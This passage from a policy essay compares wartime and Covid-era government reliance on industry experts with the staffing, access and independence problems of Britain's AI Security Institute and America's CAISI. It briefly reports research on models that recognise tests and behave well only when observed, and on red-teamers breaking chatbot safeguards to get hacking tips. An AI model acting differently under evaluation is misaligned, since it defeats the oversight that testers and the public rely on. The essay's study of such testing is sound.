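The FDA was partly involved in Warp Speed at first. In his letter of resignation from the agency, Peter Marks (2025), who ran the FDA centre that approves vaccines, wrote that he had conceived the programme in March 2020 with Robert Kadlec, a senior health department official. When the programme began that May, Marks was due to oversee its work on vaccines, and Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drugs centre, its work on treatments. Both planned to keep their FDA posts but stand aside from approval decisions on Covid-19 products, as Florko (2020) reported for the health news site STAT.

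Critics objected to the officials holding both jobs, not to their owning shares. FDAnews' *Top FDA Directors Recuse Themselves From COVID-19 Product Review Decisions* notes that FDA officials may not hold stakes in businesses the agency regulates. According to PharmTech (2020), the critics thought that someone trying to produce a vaccine by the end of the year would struggle to judge how much evidence it needed. Recusal addressed this concern but took the FDA's top vaccine official out of the most important vaccine decision in decades.

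Marks left Warp Speed within days and returned to the FDA full time. According to a memo to FDA staff, the White House now had enough other experts. In *US Food and Drug Administration struggles to remain independent*, Owermohle (2020) cites people familiar with the events who gave a different explanation. They said Marks had clashed with Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, over how the government was prioritising vaccines, and one official said he "quit in disgust". They also said he had decided he would be more useful running the office with the final say on approval.

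These sources were anonymous, and Marks still wrote proudly of Warp Speed in 2025, so he was probably not disgusted with the whole programme. The clash and his wish to return to regulating are better-supported reasons for his leaving. He could then review Covid-19 vaccines again, and Citeline's *COVID-19 Staff Shakeup* reported that former FDA leaders welcomed the change. Woodcock made the opposite choice and left her centre to work on Warp Speed.

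The FDA still had some contact with Warp Speed. Shah, Marks and Hahn (2020), all senior FDA officials at the time, wrote that the agency had advised the programme on safety and on how trials should measure success, but that a line separated the programme's funding from FDA review. Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, told Congress that the agency "drew a bright line" (Williams, *Hahn Vows Regulatory Independence From Operation Warp Speed*). Yet he also planned to join Warp Speed's discussions while staying out of its decisions, according to Pink Sheet's *Hahn Pledges FDA Independence While Maintaining Role On Warp Speed*. Technical advice compromised the FDA less than Marks's original role would have, since he would have been responsible for delivering a vaccine while running the office that reviewed it.

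### When the companies wanted a strict judge

The strongest pressure on the FDA that autumn came from the White House. The agency wanted two months of follow-up data before authorising a vaccine, which made authorisation before the November election almost impossible. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, told Hahn to drop the plan, according to *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020). Another official said Meadows was only worried about confusing companies in the middle of their trials. FDA scientists quietly put a shortened version of the guidelines in an appendix to papers for an outside committee. The White House cleared the full guidelines later the same day.

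Vaccine makers sided with the FDA. Executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck called for the guidelines' release. In September the heads of nine drug companies had already promised to seek approval only after a large final-stage trial had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective, according to *Reassuring the Public and Clinical Community About the Scientific Review and Approval* (2020). The companies had a commercial reason to want a credible judge, because a company gains little from a vaccine that people are afraid to take. In a poll that Shah and colleagues cited, 31% of American adults were unsure whether they would take a Covid-19 vaccine and 20% said they would refuse.

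The FDA's independence still depended on its leaders' willingness to use it. Earlier in 2020, with the same legal powers, the agency had authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients without good evidence and under pressure from the White House. It later reversed the decision.

### The AI institutes are on the judging side

A vaccine buyer and a vaccine maker both want a product that works, even if they disagree about the price. A government and an AI lab also both want to avoid a disaster. But an AI model can work well for nearly all its customers and still help a few people build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Testers look for such dangers, and their most useful finding may be a reason to delay a sale.

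Former lab employees at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, can help to design and run the tests and interpret the results. No regulator repeats the institutes' work in the way that the MHRA and the FDA repeated the vaccine buyers' work. The company that made a model usually keeps the power to decide whether to release it.

AISI's work is therefore closer to a medicines regulator's than to the VTF's, so Bingham's success is weak evidence that insiders can safely do AISI's work. The United States treats buying from an industry differently from regulating it. It let Slaoui keep about $10 million of shares in a vaccine maker while he advised the buyers, but it does not let FDA officials own any stake in the companies they regulate.

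CAISI has a problem similar to Marks's. It tests companies' models, but it is also industry's main point of contact in government and belongs to a department that promotes American business. Marks could solve his problem by giving up one job, but CAISI's staff can't, because both jobs are part of the centre's official remit.

### Three replies

AISI cannot block a release, so a defender of AI insiders can argue that its staff have little power to abuse. Araujo and colleagues make the related point that leaving regulation to other agencies makes it easier for an institute to work with companies on the science. A biased test result cannot by itself put a dangerous model on the market, but it can remove a reason for delay. A lab that is unsure whether to wait may go ahead after a reassuring result, and ministers may assume that someone has checked. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern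 that voluntary cooperation may weaken the appetite for regulation. If so, a lenient tester could affect decisions beyond a single release.

They see some advantage in combining technical expertise with regulatory power, as the European Union's AI Office does, because the rules might then make more technical sense. Giving AISI the same powers would make its findings harder to ignore, but a biased insider could also do much more damage.

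A second reply is that many recruits left the labs because they were worried about the risks. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, is a good example, and people like him may well be stricter than academics who have never seen inside a lab. Some may be too strict with an employer they left in anger. But a lab will complain if it thinks a test was unfair and has no reason to complain about an unduly good result, so an institute will hear much more about its staff's excessive strictness than about their leniency. A worried recruit may also become less worried, or start to think about going back to a lab.

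The third reply is that buying also involves sharp conflicts of interest. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told KFF Health News that, with advisers holding such stakes, "we don't know if these vaccines are being developed based on merit". The two advisers who owned Pfizer shares worked on treatments, not on the company's $1.95 billion vaccine order. But an adviser who did influence such an order could do a lot of damage, even if the vaccine worked perfectly. A 1% higher price would have cost taxpayers an extra $19.5 million.

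Outsiders could not easily check such prices. GAO found that the government had committed at least $8 billion of Warp Speed's first $10 billion or so through flexible agreements exempt from the normal federal purchasing rules. GAO had previously warned that such agreements can reduce accountability. Separating Warp Speed from the FDA did not address this problem, because the FDA judges whether a vaccine works and does not review whether the government paid too much for it.

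### One engineer in three jobs

Suppose an engineer leaves AI company A after five years and joins the government. The engineer has sold all their shares in A but still has friends there and might want to return.

In the first job, the engineer chooses between A and a rival, B, to supply software to the tax office. B's system is just as good and £10 million cheaper, but the engineer gives extra weight to features that only A offers. B knows what it bid and can challenge the decision. An auditor can compare the scores, and if A's software is poor, tax officials will notice within months. Clear criteria would make this kind of favouritism harder. Warp Speed, for example, looked for vaccines that could enter final-stage trials by autumn 2020 and companies that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

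In the second job, the engineer shares out time on a government supercomputer. A, B and several universities all ask for more than they need, as factories and military buyers did with steel in 1942. The engineer gives A half the time because its project is supposedly the most urgent. The others know they got less than they wanted, but so did everyone. They need to see all the applications to show that anything was wrong. A small company that never heard about the scheme will not complain.

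In the third job, the engineer tests A's newest model. The institute asks it 200 times for help with a biological weapon, and has agreed to report a high risk if the model gives serious help more than ten times. The model seems to do so 12 times, but three of the answers are borderline. The engineer knows how carefully A trains its models and honestly believes the three are harmless, so the count falls to nine and the institute reports a low risk.

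A is pleased with the result. B never sees the answers, and the institute cannot publish them without helping someone build a weapon. Unless a colleague grades the same answers, probably nobody will question the result before the model goes on sale.

| Job | What could go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | The government pays too much or gets worse software | The losing bidder at once, auditors and users later |
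| Sharing out computer time | Better projects wait while A's goes ahead | Other applicants may suspect it, but need the full records to prove it |
| Grading A's model | A dangerous model goes on sale with a reassuring result | A colleague who grades the same answers, or the public after an incident |

Waiting for an incident would be a poor way to find out that testers are too lenient. Suppose each model approved by careful testers has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and lenient testers double this to 2%. After ten models, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% with the careful testers and 18% with the lenient ones. More than four times out of five, the lenient testers would have had no incidents.

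The FDA's approach to vaccines offers a partial remedy. In June 2020, before most of the large trials began, it recommended that a vaccine prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30%. A vaccine estimated to prevent 55% of cases, with a margin of error from 25% to 75%, would have fallen short even if the government had wanted to approve it. The FDA had not usually set such figures in advance.

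AI institutes could set more of their thresholds before testing begins, but this would not have stopped the engineer, who got under the threshold by reclassifying three answers. The institute would also need someone without ties to A to grade the borderline cases. In a field this small, the person best able to do that may be a former employee of B, whose biases are probably different.

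## Does the state stay dependent on the firms?

If an AI institute needs a former employee of one lab to check the work of a former employee of another, it depends on the labs for both. Most emergency programmes start out relying on industry for expert staff, because the government has had no time to train its own. Whether the dependence lasts varies with what the government lacks, since it can end one shortage quickly and still face another decades later. It may lack people who understand the industry, or have the people but lack information that firms keep to themselves, such as how they train their models. It may also lack access, because it can only inspect a plant or test a product if the owner agrees.

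### The quarrel of 1944

By 1943 the War Production Board (WPB) had largely solved its problems of information and access. Thousands of plants had to report to it on their metal, and breaking the board's orders on scarce materials was a crime. But executives still ran much of the board, and in 1944 they quarrelled over when factories should go back to making civilian goods.

Donald Nelson wanted to let manufacturers with no war work resume civilian production while the fighting continued. The armed forces feared that this would tempt workers away from munitions plants. The plan was delayed, and critics blamed big business. The largest companies would be busy with war orders until the end of the war, so smaller competitors that restarted early could take their customers. The critics suspected the board's executives of preventing this. Much of the suspicion fell on Nelson's vice-chairman, Charles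 Wilson, a former president of General Electric.

Wilson resigned that August. *U.S. WAR PRODUCTION* (1944), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, reports that he had tried to leave before, and that on 19 August President Roosevelt had asked him to stay until Germany surrendered. After the news that Nelson was going to China, Wilson wrote to Roosevelt that members of Nelson's personal staff had inspired unfair attacks on Wilson, including stories that he opposed even a partial return to civilian production. Nelson had told Wilson that he neither knew of nor approved of the attacks. Roosevelt reluctantly let Wilson go and made a former vice-chairman, Julius Krug, acting head of the board.

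The charge against the large companies is plausible, since they had a reason to want everyone to restart together. But the Army, with troops fighting in France, had its own reason to object and would probably have done so even if nobody from General Electric had worked at the board. Nelson's position also suited his old trade, since he came from Sears, Roebuck, and a retailer with no refrigerators to sell would want factories to make them again. Each man may simply have seen the problem as his industry did.

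Krug had spent most of his career in public power agencies, so a public servant ran the board for the last year of the war. But the board closed in November 1945, and the government did not keep most of its staff. Harry Truman, who had led the attack on dollar-a-year men as a senator, was president when the Korean War began. He brought Wilson back from General Electric to direct mobilisation, and the Commerce Department borrowed executives again. The government also revived the wartime plan for rationing steel, copper and aluminium from its written procedures, but it had not kept people who knew which companies exaggerated their needs.

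### After the vaccines

Britain let its vaccine specialists go even faster. After the Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) closed in October 2022, a House of Commons committee wrote to ask the health minister, Neil O'Brien, who in government was now leading the work with regulators, industry and universities that a new pandemic would require, according to Research Professional News' *Government questioned on its coordination of work with regulators, industry and universities*.

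The taskforce had proposed an answer two years earlier. In December 2020, when vaccinations began, it prepared a report calling for a national vaccine agency to look after manufacturing, scaling up and supply chains. The government did not publish it. *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency* (Wise, 2024), an article in the medical journal BMJ, reported that Clive Dix eventually gave it to the committee. Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency, the body responsible for preparing for the next pandemic, told the MPs in February 2024 that she had not previously seen the recommendations.

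Harries said that her agency had set up a centre to develop and evaluate vaccines, and that within months it would create "something similar" to the taskforce. A centre like this keeps scientists in government, but it would not necessarily preserve knowledge of factories and suppliers, which was much of what Kate Bingham's team had contributed.

The country's capacity for Covid testing was shrinking too. Two large laboratories told the committee that their contracts were about to end, and the agency had closed a third, the Rosalind Franklin laboratory, and put its lease up for sale. Harries defended that decision, saying the laboratory had added little to the country's total testing. She thought a pandemic on this scale might come once in a hundred years, and that a sensible policy would keep some of the capacity but not all of it.

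A small permanent agency might still be cheap. If it cost £50 million a year, it would cost £5 billion over a century at today's prices. Britain lost roughly £600 million of output a day in 2020. At that rate, the agency would pay for itself by shortening one slump by a little over eight days. But ministers would have to pay every year for a benefit that most of them would never see. Money alone would not keep the agency competent, because buyers with nothing to buy for decades would forget how to do it. Dix's agency would have needed regular work, such as buying seasonal vaccines or paying for practice production runs.

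In December 2022 the government agreed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which then built a vaccine plant in Oxfordshire. The plant gives Britain mRNA manufacturing that it lacked in 2020. But Moderna owns the plant and employs the people who know how to run it, so the partnership makes vaccines easier to get in an emergency without improving the state's ability to judge them.

### Tours of duty

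The AI institutes have not closed, but their staff may not stay long. According to The New York Times, some people at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) call their time there a government "tour of duty". Most salaries there are capped at £145,000 (about $195,000 in 2026), so one year on a $2 million package at a lab would pay about as much as ten years at that cap.

Some of the institute's best people have never had a career at a lab. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, was 25 in the spring of 2026. After studying at Harvard, he had chosen AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. His team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The state can evidently develop some of this expertise itself, but it then has to compete with the labs to keep it.

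Short stays have an advantage for people who come from the labs, because the labs change their methods quickly. Someone who left one in 2024 may know little about how it trains models now. Suppose an institute fills 100 posts with people straight from the labs, who arrive at a steady rate and all stay equally long.

| Length of stay | Recruits needed each year | Average time since leaving a lab |
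|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 50 | 1 year |
| 4 years | 25 | 2 years |

An institute that keeps people for four years instead of two has far less recruiting to do, but their knowledge of the labs is on average twice as old. Raising pay can't solve both problems. The institute could keep a permanent core of testers and bring in a few recent lab employees at a time to tell them what has changed. It would still depend on the labs for current information, but not for its ordinary work.

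Many of those who leave will go to the companies they tested. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, came from the White House and joined Anthropic in 2025. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that AI companies use such hiring to get lax rules and lucrative contracts. As with patent examiners, the worry is about how officials behave before they leave, and Kelly's move alone is not evidence of how she behaved in office.

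Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who went on to evaluate models for CAISI, is a stranger case because he has not left the agency. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when the foundation announced the appointments.

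He has agreed to stand aside from all CAISI work on OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, whoever made them. That is the right scope, since a harsh report on a rival could also help OpenAI. But it means one of the government's most experienced evaluators can't work on evaluations. He may well do more good on the committee, where he can question a company's plans before it has a finished model. Still, the government has lost some of a current employee's expertise to a company it tests.

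### What the labs agree to show

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government therefore learned how urgent the problem was partly from the companies it would later test.

AISI still needs the firms' consent to test their models, which they sometimes share before release. It attacks the models, and the firms try to fix the problems it reports. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

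The institute does not get information about how the companies train their leading models. This matters more as models improve. AISI is studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model does, a good test result may mean very little, but the training records might show whether the model had ever been rewarded for behaving well only under observation.

CAISI's agreements show how much access a government can get by asking. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what capabilities a thief or determined hacker could use.

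The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across the government. This helps the labs, which can't legally obtain much of what the government knows about weapons. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described specific security improvements that followed tests by CAISI and AISI. Relying on the companies' consent works well for finding security problems, which they want to hear about, but it is less reliable when the tests are likely to show that a model's release should be delayed.

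CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that both partnerships were continuing on updated terms. The announcement did not explain what had changed. Because the parties can rewrite these agreements whenever the politics change, the institute has access for now, but the public has little assurance that it will still have it next year.

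Britain's experience shows that such access can be fragile. In April 2026 AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But in September the American government asked labs to let its agencies test new models before AISI did. That same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

Which government tests a model first could matter a great deal. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that gives the American government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. If American agencies used all 30 days and AISI had to wait for them to finish, it would receive a model on the same day as the public. Hiring more people from the labs would not help. A British law might not help much either, since the companies are mostly American and would still have to obey the American government.

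The United States also depends on the companies for information, but it has powers over them that Britain lacks. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models after a directive from the Commerce Department. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI then agreed to a limited rollout of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

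Officials still have to decide when to use such powers, and the administration has turned to the companies for help with that. In May it was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the process for vetting models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The review process it was finalising in August applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Once an open model is released, anyone can download the files, so the government can test it without permission, but nobody can withdraw it.

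### Orders from above

CAISI has had trouble with the administration as well as the companies. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

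A week earlier OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI. A company may want a credible tester for the same reason that vaccine makers wanted a strict FDA, or it may prefer one federal tester to fifty state laws. The government's order to stop publishing limited CAISI's influence that summer more than any known refusal by a lab did. The order also probably left the companies better informed than the public, since CAISI could keep testing and its agreements encourage it to share information with developers.

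By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that political appointees might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

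The VTF's history gives the optimists some support. Bingham insisted on a direct line to the prime minister, and it helped the taskforce move quickly. But she and Boris Johnson both wanted her vaccine purchases to succeed, whereas a tester may have to tell the president that an American company's best model is too dangerous to sell. CAISI has had no permanent head since July and lost a director within days in April, so its staff have good reason to think that unwelcome findings could end a career.

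The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Publication makes it harder for a minister to hide a bad result and lets outsiders notice if the tests become easier. AISI publishes more than CAISI now does, but it also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

### A legal right to look

Several groups want the law to require oversight, so that it no longer depends on the firms' consent. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked for compulsory, independent audits.

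Congress has three serious bills to consider, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

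A law that let evaluators choose a few records to inspect would be worth more than one that required companies to supply many records of their own choosing. Suppose a lab carries out 200 training runs in a year and ten of them contain signs of a serious problem. An evaluator who picks 20 runs at random has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and with 40 runs the chance is about 90%. If the company chooses which runs to hand over, the evaluator could read 190 of them and see nothing wrong.

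The government would also need enough people to use its new right. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that such a rule would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. If the labs released 20 models in a year and CAISI could test 15, five would legally go on sale untested. The paper also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

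### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different way to see how companies train their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier lab with access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and suggested the non-profit evaluator METR as one organisation that could do this.

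Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. It had begun working with them by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay made them one of five principles for legislation, and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes its argument that without them "it is difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say". The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

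Wariness is reasonable when a company proposes how it should be supervised. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

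Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic soon said that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Public criticism may have prompted that decision, which is an argument for publishing such drafts before lawmakers adopt them. In the November essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release and internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

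Even if evaluators' pay can't depend on their results, they still have a conflict of interest, because the lab they evaluate decides whether to hire them again. Congress could fix this by charging each lab a fee and letting the regulator choose and pay the evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who could end the access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI testing by agreement | The government | The lab |
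| Outside evaluators whom a lab invites in | Depends on the agreement | The lab |
| Registered evaluators under Anthropic's October draft | The lab may | The lab could choose another evaluator |
| Government evaluators inside labs under the SAFE AI draft | The government | Congress, by changing the law, or the evaluators' superiors |

Even a government evaluator might become less independent after moving into a company's offices. Someone who eats lunch with the company's engineers every day will come to like some of them and to understand why each delay is inconvenient. Evaluators who only visit can keep their distance more easily, but they see less. A government can roughly estimate how much independence it could lose and still be better off with evaluators on site.

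Suppose a visiting tester notices 30% of a lab's serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the government learns of 28.5%. A resident evaluator notices 80% but has grown so sympathetic to the lab that they report only 60% of those, so the government learns of 48%. The resident would have to withhold nearly two-thirds of what they noticed before the visitor became more useful. These figures are invented, and they leave out a further harm of silence, which is that the public would be falsely reassured by knowing an evaluator was in the building. But they suggest that residents could be less independent than visitors and still be worth having.

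Governments have some experience of limiting inspectors' sympathy for the firms they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them to a different site after several years. An AI regulator could move its resident inspectors more often and have those at different labs review one another's reports. It could also bar inspectors from joining a lab they had inspected until a year or two after they leave the regulator, although this would make them harder to recruit.

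None of this would protect resident officials from their own government. An official inside a lab could see every training run and still work for someone who forbids publication, as CAISI's testers do now. A law could require the regulator to send the resident officials' main findings to Congress within a fixed time, with dangerous technical details removed.

Resident posts could also reduce the state's dependence on lab recruits. A young official who spent two years on a government salary watching training runs at Anthropic, and two more at OpenAI, would learn much of what only insiders know, including some of the problems that appear only at the largest scale. But the labs would then have a strong reason to hire that official.
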